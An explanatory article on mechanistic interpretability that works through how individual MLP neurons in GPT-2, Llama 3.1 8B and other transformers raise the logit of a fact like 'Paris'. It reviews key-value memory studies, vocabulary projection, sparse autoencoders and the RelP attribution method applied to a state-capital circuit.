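# What a single neuron that promotes "Paris" shows about how language models store facts

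## How can one neuron raise the probability of "Paris"?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Given "The capital of France is", a well-trained model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". Nobody entered that fact by hand, and the model has no database to look it up in, so the fact must somehow be stored in the weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, try to find out where and in what form it is stored.

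Researchers have found neurons that respond to text about capitals, or about one place, and that raise the probability of particular words. These findings make it attractive to think that a single neuron stores a single fact. Judging that idea takes some arithmetic, mostly no harder than multiplication, and attention to which word of the prompt the neuron acts on.

### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

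Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and much of the early research used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Rare words take several tokens, so experiments on factual recall often score only the first token of an answer ("Wash" for "Washington"). "Paris" counts as one token here.

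At each token position, the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2). A stack of layers updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector after a layer equals the vector before it plus the attention output and the MLP output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual stream as this running sum.

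After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The logit of "Paris" is the dot product of the final vector and the unembedding vector of "Paris", which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

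Because the final vector is a sum of contributions, the logit of "Paris" is too. It therefore makes sense to ask how much one component added to that logit.

### The MLP as a sum over neurons

An MLP block consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The inner layer is wide: 3,072 units per block in the smallest GPT-2, and 14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. Each of these units is an MLP neuron. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the block's output neuron by neuron. For an input vector x, leaving out bias terms:

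activation of neuron i: aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here kᵢ is the neuron's key, its vector of input weights, and vᵢ is its value, its vector of output weights. The dot product with the key measures how strongly the residual stream points along the key's direction. The function f sends most negative results to zero or close to it and lets positive ones through. Its output is a single number, the activation. The block multiplies the value by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The terms "key" and "value" come from a comparison with lookup memories, which match a query against stored keys and return the associated values. Mor Geva had proposed this interpretation of MLP blocks with different co-authors in 2021.

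Training fixes both the key and the value, so only the activation changes from prompt to prompt. A neuron can therefore only add more or less of one fixed direction to the residual stream. Each token that passes through the smallest GPT-2 receives 36,864 such additions, most of them tiny.

Because the value is fixed, we can estimate its effect on the output without running the model. Multiplying the value by the unembedding gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. This is called the vocabulary projection. When the neuron's activation is positive, it promotes the tokens with the highest scores. For one GPT-2 neuron, these included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi".

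Not every list of top tokens is this easy to interpret. Geva and colleagues sampled ten value vectors from each of GPT-2's twelve layers and had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of each. The students connected about 37% of those tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. The difference is good evidence that the projection picks up real patterns, but well over half of the top tokens remain unexplained. The true share of meaningful tokens may be higher, because a pattern such as "villages in Europe near rivers" is hard to spot in a bare list. The value vector alone also doesn't show whether the neuron's key responds to the same subject that the value promotes.

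### Gated neurons and the minus sign

GPT-2's neurons have one key each. Most newer open models, including Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen2.5, use gated MLPs, in which every neuron has two. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the formula. Call the two keys g (the gate vector) and w (the linear input vector):

a = Swish(g · x) × (w · x)

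Swish is a smooth curve that stays close to its input for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones. In between it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest. Gemma uses a similar curve, GeLU, in the same place. In either case the gate decides roughly whether the neuron is on, and the second key decides how strongly it fires and in which direction. A few invented readings show the range:

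| Gate reading (g · x) | Linear reading (w · x) | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | adds the value strongly |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | subtracts the value strongly |
| −0.5 | 2 | −0.4 | subtracts the value weakly |
| −8 | 2 | −0.005 | almost none |

A neuron with a strongly negative activation is still active. The block subtracts the neuron's value, which raises the tokens at the bottom of the vocabulary projection and lowers those at the top. The sign of the activation is an accident of training and means nothing by itself. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the sign of both the linear input vector and the value leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel.

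A neuron's positive and negative activations can occur on quite different text. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce built a system that automatically described the most positive and most negative activations separately for all 458,752 MLP neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron reaches its lowest values on text about Portland, Puget Sound and other parts of the Pacific Northwest, and its highest values on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra". A single description of both, something like "places in America", would have missed the contrast between west and east.

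Labels such as "L23/N8079-" identify a neuron and the sign of its activation. Arora and colleagues use them, together with the Transluce descriptions, in their work on the same model. "L23" is the layer, counting from zero, so it is the twenty-fourth of 32. "N8079" is the neuron's number within that layer's MLP, and the trailing minus refers to its negative activations. When L23/N8079- is active, the MLP subtracts that neuron's value, so the tokens it promotes are at the bottom of the vocabulary projection and the tokens it suppresses are at the top.

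### From an activation to a probability

Take the vector at the final position of the prompt and split off the part that one neuron contributed there. Write u for the unembedding vector of "Paris". Then

logit of "Paris" = u · (everything else + a v) = u · (everything else) + a (v · u)

The last term, a × (v · u), is the neuron's direct effect on "Paris". The dot product v · u is the entry for "Paris" in the vocabulary projection. It depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt, while the activation a changes with the prompt. The direct effect is zero if the neuron does not fire or if its value v is perpendicular to u.

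As an invented example, suppose the residual stream contains a "France" feature, which is 1 when the text concerns France and 0 otherwise, and a "capital of" feature that works the same way. A neuron's key adds the two, and its threshold is 1.5. On a prompt about French cheese or the capital of Peru, the sum is 1 and the neuron doesn't activate. On a prompt about the capital of France, the sum is 2, which exceeds the threshold by 0.5. If the weights scale that margin to an activation of 2.0, and the dot product of the neuron's value with the unembedding vector of "Paris" is 0.6, the neuron directly raises the "Paris" logit by 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2.

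The softmax exponentiates logits, so adding 1.2 to the logit of "Paris", with all other logits unchanged, multiplies the odds of "Paris" by e^1.2, or about 3.3. If the rest of the model had given "Paris" a probability of 10%, the neuron would raise the odds from 1:9 to 3.3:9, a probability of about 27%. The same neuron would raise a probability of 1% to only about 3%, and one of 90% to about 97%. Researchers usually compare neurons by their effect on logits because the change in probability depends as much on the rest of the model as on the neuron.

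The example assumes that all other logits stay unchanged, but a real neuron changes nearly all of them, because its value vector has a nonzero dot product with nearly every token's unembedding vector. If the invented neuron also added 1.2 to the logit for "Lyon", the odds of "Paris" against "Lyon" would not change. Similarly, a neuron that raises the logit of every capital city by the same amount raises the odds of "Paris" against "cheese" but doesn't help the model choose between "Paris" and "Berlin".

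An effect of 1.2 is ordinary for a dominant neuron. Geva and colleagues looked at cases where an MLP block in a 24-layer GPT-2 moved the model's eventual answer into first place. The ten neurons that contributed most to the block's output had direct effects on that answer averaging 1.3, compared with about 0.01 for ten neurons picked at random. The effects of the top ten ranged from −4.9 to 8.5, so some dominant neurons lowered the eventual answer's score.

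Those scores and the formula above leave out the normalisation that most transformers apply to the final vector before the unembedding. Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then rescales each entry by a learned factor. The real contribution to the logit is closer to a (v · u) / s, where s depends on everything that every component has added to the vector. Raw products are therefore not in the units of the final logits, and comparing them across prompts can mislead. A neuron can also lower the "Paris" logit by adding a large vector unrelated to Paris, since that increases s and shrinks every other contribution. Arora and colleagues fix s at its value on the given prompt, which makes the sum exact again for that prompt. Geva and colleagues left normalisation out of their formulas and checked separately that their findings held when it was included.

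A larger limitation is that the formula counts only the direct path from the neuron to the unembedding. All later layers also receive what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and they may amplify it, cancel it or turn it into something else. The direct path is the only one for a neuron in the last layer, but it may account for only a small part of the effect of a neuron in layer 3.

### Where in the prompt the recall happens

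The invented neuron needs "France" and "capital of" in the same vector. The model predicts the word after "The capital of France is" from the vector at "is". The token "is" carries no information about France, so that information must reach its vector from elsewhere.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the route in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the answer "Apple". In the first stage, early MLP blocks add information associated with the subject to the vector at the subject's last token, which is "France" in the example. At a late layer of GPT-2, for instance, the vector for "Iron Man" projects onto "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Geva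 and colleagues measured this enrichment as the share of the 50 top-ranked tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. The share climbs through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLP blocks in GPT-2 reduced it by about 88%, whereas zeroing attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%.

Attention then carries information to the final token, first from the words that express the relation ("capital of") and then from the subject. Blocking the final token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention block added a vector to the final position whose top token was the model's eventual answer,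 compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. When attention blocks produced the answer, it had ranked about 1,000th on average in the enriched subject vector, so the blocks were selecting it from many other associations, not just passing it along.

This account comes from two GPT-style models and may not hold for every model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP blocks play a key part in GPT-based models, but finds that factual associations are concentrated more in attention in Qwen-based models. The measurements also rely on projecting intermediate vectors onto the vocabulary, which Geva and colleagues describe as an approximation that is less accurate in early layers.

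The account distinguishes two kinds of neuron that could both be called a "Paris neuron". A neuron active at the subject position, on the token "France", has no direct effect on the answer, even if "Paris" ranks high in its vocabulary projection, because the model computes its prediction at another position. Such a neuron can affect the answer only if attention later carries what it added to the position of the prediction. Gerstner and Schütze give mapping Ireland to Dublin as an example of what such a neuron might do, and they hypothesize that neurons of roughly this type carry out much of the subject enrichment that the 2023 work described.

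A neuron active at the answer position, on the token "is", has a direct effect, and the formula applies to it. But by the time a late neuron fires there, attention may already have delivered "Paris". A neuron whose key responds to the "Paris" direction and whose value adds more of it would amplify that answer, firing on the right prompts and raising the right logit without contributing any knowledge of France. A neuron that responds to "capital of" and raises the logits of capitals in general would also contribute no knowledge of France.

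What a neuron at "France" can do depends on word order, because attention in these models can't draw on later words. In "The capital of France is", the words "capital of" come before "France", so a neuron there could in principle combine the two, as the invented neuron does. In "France has as its capital the city of", the word "capital" comes after "France", so a neuron at "France" can at most help make many facts about France available at once.

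### Four claims about a "Paris neuron"

Someone who says they have found a neuron for the capital of France could be making any of the following claims, listed from weakest to strongest. People often present evidence for one claim as evidence for the next.

1. The neuron's output favours the token "Paris". The vocabulary projection, with due attention to the sign, is enough to establish this. It requires no prompt, and it leaves open whether the neuron ever fires when someone asks about France.

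2. The neuron helps produce the answer on a given prompt. This requires the activation as well as the weights. The direct effect is a first estimate for a neuron at the answer position. A better test is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces the activation with zero or an average and watches the logit of "Paris"; that also catches effects that pass through later layers. The amplifier would pass this test, and so would the neuron that raises all capitals.

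3. The neuron gives access to knowledge about an entity. Here the subject is France and not "Paris". If the claim is true, removing the neuron should damage answers about the French language and the French currency along with the capital, and switching it on by hand in a prompt that never mentions France should make the model answer as though it did. Its own value need not resemble any of those answers, because later components may supply them.

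4. The neuron stores the fact. On this claim the link between France, capital and Paris lies in the neuron's own key and value, so that removing the neuron removes the fact under every phrasing and leaves the capital of Germany and the currency of France alone. The claim does not strictly include the third one, since a neuron could hold a single fact and open up nothing else, but it demands more of the evidence, because it has to exclude the possibility that the fact lies in the joint weights of many neurons. Even the invented neuron fails here. Its key and value spell out the fact as plainly as anyone could wish, and yet without it the model still gave "Paris" a probability of 10%, in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. Some other part of the network must have favoured "Paris" already.

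## How often does a neuron promote the token that its trigger calls for?

A neuron's output favours "Paris" because of its value. To help with questions about France, the neuron also needs a key that fires on text where "Paris" should come next. If neurons worked like entries in a lookup table, each key would pick out a kind of text, and its value would promote the word that usually follows.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested how often a neuron promotes the token that its trigger calls for. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had pointed out in 2019 that MLP blocks resemble key-value memories, and Geva and her co-authors examined what the keys and values of a trained model contain. Their model is small and old by current standards, with 16 layers and 247 million parameters. It was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of more than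 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, for a total of 65,536. The neurons have no gates, and their activations are never negative.

### What makes a key fire

Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer, 160 in all. They computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text, where a prefix is a sentence cut off after some word. For each neuron, graduate students read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations and looked for patterns that at least three of them shared. The students labelled each pattern as shallow (a shared word or phrase) or semantic (a shared topic).

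Every key had at least one identifiable pattern, and the average was 3.6. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. For example, one neuron in layer 1 fired on prefixes ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns became more common from layer 10 upwards, and one neuron in layer 16 fired on text about television shows, whatever the last word was. A second experiment, on 1,600 neurons, gave consistent results. Deleting the last word of a prefix changed the activation more than deleting the first, but deleting the last word had less effect in the upper layers.

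Finding "a pattern for every key" is a weaker result than it sounds. Neurons had 3.6 patterns on average, so a typical neuron fires on several kinds of text. A pattern also had to appear in only three of a neuron's top 25 prefixes. Those 25 are fewer than one in four million of the prefixes tested on it, so they show little about its behaviour at moderate activations. For one neuron in layer 5, nearly all of the top prefixes end in "press", including "She decides not to press" and "At the post-match press". The neuron responds to both senses of the word, and no single next word would suit both.

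### Whether the value agrees with the key

Geva and colleagues compared the two halves of each neuron by checking whether the top token in its value's vocabulary projection matched the token that followed the prefix that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but agreement rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%. A token picked at random from the model's vocabulary of roughly 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time.

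The best agreement is almost 9,000 times the chance rate, but more than 96% of neurons fail the test even where agreement is highest. The chance rate is also a slightly low baseline, because some words are far more common than others. If "the" ranked first in 5% of the values and followed 5% of the prefixes, it alone would produce 0.25% agreement even if keys and values were unrelated. Pairing each value with another neuron's prefix would have given a fairer baseline. On the other hand, a value fails the test even if it ranks the right word second out of 270,000, and Geva and colleagues found that the right word tended to move up the ranking in higher layers.

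They then picked out the 100 values that put the most probability on their top token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For these they checked the 50 strongest prefixes of each key instead of just one. In 46 cases, at least one of the 50 prefixes continued with the value's top token. In the other 54, none did. Even among the successes the match ranged from nearly perfect to barely there, as six examples from the paper show:

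| Layer | Value's top token | Share of the 50 prefixes that continue with it | A matching context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | part | 92% | "owing in large part" |
| 16 | line | 84% | "one ship of the line" |
| 15 | each | 68% | "bees and wasps resemble each" |
| 16 | played | 16% | an actress's role in a film, followed by "(played" |
| 13 | extratropical | 4% | "large scale storms such as extratropical" |
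| 12 | jail | 4% | "sentenced to twenty days in jail" |

The neurons with the best matches complete fixed phrases, where the last two or three words nearly determine the next one. The "jail" neuron is closer to what a "Paris" neuron would have to do, since the right word depends on what the sentence is about, and only two of its 50 prefixes matched. Six examples are too few to establish a trend. A low score may also be partly due to counting only one exact token as a match. A prefix that ends "twenty days in" could just as well continue with "prison" or "custody", and it would be reasonable for a value to promote all of these words.

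### Values that promote groups of words

The 2022 study by Geva and colleagues, in which students connected 37% of the top tokens of GPT-2's values to a concept, was designed to catch such groups. A pattern counted if at least four of a value's top 30 tokens shared it. The results were clearer for the WikiText model, where the students used the same method and matched 55.1% of the top tokens across 160 values, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. They sorted the patterns into semantic ones (such as mammals), syntactic ones (such as past-tense verbs) and names. The random vectors produced no semantic or syntactic patterns, so the whole 22.7% came from names, which fill much of the model's vocabulary.

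A value promoted 1.5 concepts on average in the WikiText model and 1.1 in GPT-2. One value in layer 6 promotes "front", "ahead", "rear", "aft", "upstream" and "northbound", as well as "name" and "surname". Geva and colleagues concluded that values represent general concepts rather than specific tokens. If "Paris" is a value's top token, the tokens ranked below it therefore help show which concept the value promotes. "Lyon" and "Marseille" would suggest French cities, and "Berlin" and "Madrid" would suggest European capitals, but neither list would contain the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

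Causal evidence suggests that a value's top tokens give some idea of what the value will do when active. Geva and colleagues chose ten GPT-2 values whose top tokens included words such as "safe" and "thank", and set their activations to 3 while the model continued prompts that tend to elicit abuse. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Using ten values picked by an automatic toxicity score instead reduced the share only to 52.7%. With the hand-picked values, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Because the experimenters set the activations themselves, the experiment doesn't test when the keys would activate these values.

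Researchers who examine the keys find that neurons with equally tidy lists fire for quite different reasons. Gerstner and Schütze examined six neurons in the last layers of OLMo-7B. One promotes "review" where the model already tends to predict "review". Another promotes "these" where the residual stream points to "today" or "nowadays", as in the phrase "these days". A third promotes "when" through negative activations, where "when" is absent from the residual stream but other time words are present. Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, and they concede that critics could call this cherry-picking. Still, nobody could have guessed these conditions from the values. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports more broadly that descriptions based on the text that activates a feature often differ from descriptions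 based on its vocabulary projection, and that combining the two gives a more faithful account than either alone.

### One neuron in a crowded sum

Even if a neuron's key and value agree, its output is added to those of thousands of other neurons. In the original key-value study, Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 prefixes from held-out text through the WikiText model and counted the neurons with nonzero activations. Between 10% and 50% of each layer's neurons were active at once, or roughly 400 to 2,000.

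They then projected each MLP block's whole output onto the vocabulary and compared its top token with the top token of every value in the block. In every layer, the block's top token differed from all of its values' top tokens for at least about 68% of the prefixes.

It may seem odd that a sum can favour a token that none of its parts favours. An invented example with two neurons shows how this happens:

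| | Paris | Lyon | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron that promotes French cities | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Neuron that promotes capitals | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

"Paris" is not the top token for either neuron alone, but it is when the two are combined. A search of this network for values with "Paris" as the top token would therefore miss both of the neurons that produce the answer.

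The 68% probably underestimates how often blocks work this way. Geva and colleagues' condition, as written, covers all 4,096 values in the block, active or not, so some of the remaining matches may be with neurons that contributed nothing. In 60% of the matches, the token was a very common word such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the prefix had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may "cache" very common patterns. A question about a capital city doesn't look like one of these cases.

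In the 2022 study, Geva and colleagues measured each neuron's share of a block's output as the size of its activation times the length of its value, divided by the total for all neurons in the block. The ten largest contributors typically accounted for around 5% of the total, and for more than 10% in some layers. If all 4,096 neurons contributed equally, ten would account for 0.24%, so the top ten are well above average, but most of the total comes from the other neurons.

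Even a whole MLP block seldom determines the next token alone. When a block in the WikiText model changed the top token of the residual stream, the new top token was rarely the one ranked first in the block's own output. More often it was a compromise that ranked first in neither the block's output nor the stream before it. Geva and colleagues inspected 100 changes in the last layer. In 34, the prediction moved to a related word, such as from "later" to "earlier", and in the other 66 it moved to a word distant in meaning, such as from "people" to "same".

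The 68% result is evidence against treating a block as a lookup table in which one entry matches and supplies the answer. But none of this rules out an important single neuron. The result compares top tokens, not how much each neuron promotes a given token, so a neuron whose top token is "Lyon" could still supply most of the push towards "Paris".

### Why early layers are hard to read

Agreement may be near zero in layers 1 to 10 because early neurons don't help predict the next word, or because they do and vocabulary projection fails to show it. Geva and colleagues suspected that projection was at least part of the problem, and they called it naive to assume, as they had, that all layers share one space.

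An early neuron's top tokens may not show what it does, because training fits the unembedding to the vectors that come out of the last layer, whereas the blocks in between can respond to any direction. For example, a neuron in layer 3 might write along a direction that the unembedding maps to gibberish, while a neuron in layer 12 has a key pointing along that direction and a value pointing towards "Paris". The early neuron would then lead to the right answer even though its top tokens are gibberish. Conversely, an early neuron's value may have "Paris" at the top of its list while every later block uses that direction for something else. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names the assumption that intermediate layers share a space with the unembedding as the main limitation of vocabulary projection.

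The logit lens, which projects the entire residual stream at intermediate layers, shows the problem more directly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens is biased towards some tokens until the end of the network. For two of its models, BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter OPT, the top token in more than half the layers was often the word the model had just read. An early vector that projects onto "Paris" may therefore represent the current word rather than a prediction of the next one. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominate the logit lens's top predictions in early layers, probably because nearly all tokens fall into that group. These findings concern whole residual streams, but individual values are projected in the same way, which raises the same concern about them.

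The earliest layer where a neuron's value can usefully be projected onto the vocabulary depends on the model. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) measured how sharply each value's projection singles out a few tokens. They used kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few extreme scores stand out from the rest. In OLMo 2 7B, it starts near zero before training, rises quickly and ends up highest in the middle layers, around 15 to 20, and the final ones. For their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, they used layers 18 and 22, where the residual stream lines up best with the unembedding. In Gemma 2 2B, they went as early as layer 4 because that model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output.

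This doesn't explain why the students found concepts in every layer in the 2022 annotations. A likely explanation is that a list of related words shows only that a value points towards a cluster of similar words. For an early layer, the list can't show whether adding that value makes the model more likely to produce those words next.

### Are neurons the wrong thing to read?

Weak matches and mixed lists have led many researchers to suspect that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. The most popular alternative is to use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one represents a single concept.

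Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether such features really are easier to interpret than the neurons a model already has. They scored both on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, in five models. They also scored a variant that keeps only the ten highest activations in the block, and a network with random, untrained weights. These are some of the results for a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

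| Test | Neurons | Ten most active neurons | Autoencoder features | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well a written description predicts when the unit fires | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| How well a few units reveal a property of the text | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| How cleanly units separate correlated concepts, such as gender and profession | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Neurons score close to autoencoder features on the first two tests. The features do better on the third, though Ye and colleagues found those scores unstable. The random network's column shows that a language model can describe the triggers of untrained neurons well enough to score 0.66, presumably because even random weights respond more to some words than to others. The original key-value study had no such comparison, so some of the patterns its students found might also have turned up in an untrained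 model.

Human judgement gave a similar result. One of the study's authors looked at the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, without knowing which was which, and found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features. The students had found a pattern for every key, but they needed only three similar prefixes out of 25 and were studying a different model. The exact counts deserve little weight because they come from a single annotator, but their similarity makes it hard to attribute the failures to neurons in particular.

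One SAEBench test uses similar facts, such as Japan's continent and capital, and checks whether editing the relevant units changes one attribute of an entity without changing the others. With either neurons or autoencoder features, the edits changed the intended attribute in only about 1% of cases or fewer. The other attributes stayed the same in about 95% of cases for neurons and 99% for autoencoder features, but that is easy to achieve when edits have so little effect.

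### How surprising is a value topped by "Paris"?

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, which makes 458,752 values, and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Each value has exactly one top token, so a token ranks first for about 3.6 values on average. This average depends only on the number of values and tokens, and would be the same in a model with random weights.

Finding a neuron in Llama whose value ranks "Paris" above every other token is therefore unremarkable on its own. If top tokens were spread evenly and at random, only about 3% of tokens would have no such value. Because Llama's gated neurons can also have negative activations, both ends of each list count, which doubles the average from about 3.6 values per token to about 7.2. If "Paris" only has to appear in the top 30, the length of list that the students annotated, about 108 values should qualify, even without counting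 the bottom ends. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons and 50,257 tokens, an average of only 0.7 values per token, so finding such a neuron there would be somewhat less routine.

Top tokens are spread unevenly, so the true count for "Paris" could be well above or below the average. Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude "glitch tokens", whose vectors were hardly trained and have extreme lengths. These tokens can rank first in many lists, leaving fewer for ordinary words. Ranking first can also mean little, because most values are mixtures. Avrahamy and colleagues split each value into as many as 50 components, each promoting its own set of tokens. When they removed one component and had the model decode the value, that component's tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often, and the other components' tokens appeared slightly more often. A value whose top token is "Paris" may have many components,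 only one of which concerns Paris.

The odds of a chance match depend heavily on the order of the search. Suppose a researcher starts from prompts instead, as studies of capital-city questions do, and records the 500 neurons that fire most strongly when the answer should be "Paris". If keys and values were unrelated, the expected number of these neurons with "Paris" at either end of their list would be 500 × 2 / 128,000, or about 0.008, so finding even one would be surprising. If the researcher accepts "Paris" anywhere in the top or bottom 30, the expected number rises to about 0.23, and one match is much less surprising. It therefore matters how many neurons the researcher checked and what would have counted as a match.

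A neuron that passes this stricter search has a key and a value that fit together, which is hard to explain by chance. But an amplifier, which only strengthens a "Paris" signal that attention has already supplied, would also pass, as would the "review" neuron in OLMo if the prompts were about reviews. Distinguishing such neurons from ones that contribute knowledge requires interventions on the running model.

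## What do the neurons active on capital-city questions do?

Arora and colleagues changed the activations of neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B while it answered questions about US state capitals. They wrote 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and started the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the capital should come next. The Dallas question requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had studied the same kind of question in 2025, but traced the answer through features that a separate network had learned rather than through the model's own neurons.

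Testing every neuron by ablation would take too long. Llama has 458,752 MLP neurons, each with a separate activation at every token position, so a 20-token prompt would require more than nine million runs. Arora and colleagues therefore estimated every neuron's contribution first, and intervened only on neurons with high estimates.

### How RelP scores a neuron

The estimates come from relevance patching (RelP), which Arora and colleagues developed at about the same time as another group. RelP relies on a neuron's gradient, the rate at which an output changes as the neuron's activation changes. In a linear model, multiplying the activation by the gradient gives the neuron's exact contribution.

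Transformers contain several nonlinear operations, so RelP computes the gradients in a simplified version of the model:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record every activation.
2. Choose the quantity to explain. For the capital questions, it is the sum of the five highest logits for the next token.
3. Fix the nonlinear parts at the values they had in this run. These are the number by which RMSNorm divides, the attention weights, which set how much each position takes from earlier ones, and the factor by which Swish scales its input.
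4. Go backwards through the simplified model once to get the gradient for every neuron at every position.
5. Multiply each gradient by the neuron's recorded activation.

One nonlinearity remains after step 3, because a gated neuron multiplies two readings together. If the gate reading is 3 and the linear reading is 2, the activation is about 5.7. Multiplying each reading by its gradient assigns about 5.7 to each, so the total is twice the activation. RelP halves the gradients at this point, so each reading gets about 2.9. Without this correction, the score would double every time it passed back through an MLP block.

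RelP scores include a neuron's effects through later layers, which the direct effect a × (v · u) misses. But RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't count a neuron's effect on where later attention blocks attend, such as making one attend to "Dallas" instead of "state". The choice of quantity also matters, because a neuron can score highly by raising all five top logits equally, which doesn't favor "Austin" over its closest alternatives.

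Arora and colleagues tested RelP on grammar, using sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, they kept the highest-scoring neurons and replaced the activations of all others with averages. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. Integrated gradients, an older method used in early work on knowledge neurons, needed ten backward passes and performed worse. On a public benchmark that scores attention heads and whole MLP blocks, RelP roughly tied with the best older method.

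These results make RelP a reasonable way to choose neurons, but 200 neurons may not be enough to recall a capital, since choosing among 50 cities takes much more information than choosing between "have" and "has".

### The circuit for Dallas

For each question, Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose score had an absolute value of at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Researchers call such a set of neurons, with the connections between them, a circuit.

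Each of the 257 neurons has a score of at least 0.5% in size, so the sizes add up to at least 128%, and a neuron's score can't be read as its share of the answer. The total can exceed 100% because negative scores cancel positive ones, and because when an early neuron acts through a later one, both scores include the same effect.

Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons by hand, from layers 2 to 23. These neurons were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset, often at many token positions. Removing them makes sense for studying how the model gets from Dallas to Austin, because a neuron that is active on every text probably carries little information about Texas. But they had passed the threshold, so the remaining circuit omits part of what determines the logits.

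From the 257, Arora and colleagues picked 23 neurons whose automatic descriptions, written by Transluce's system, seemed particularly meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, which match the ones that Lindsey and colleagues had found with learned features in a different model:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | the word in English; the word in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
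| State | 6 | 0–21 | the word in English; the word in several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | all four mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30–31 | words ending in "un" |

Strikingly, two research groups found the same six steps in different models with different units. But neither neuron in the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas. One responds mainly to Houston and the other to places all over Texas. That is precise enough for this question, because Houston and Dallas are in the same state, but neither neuron would help much in telling the two cities apart.

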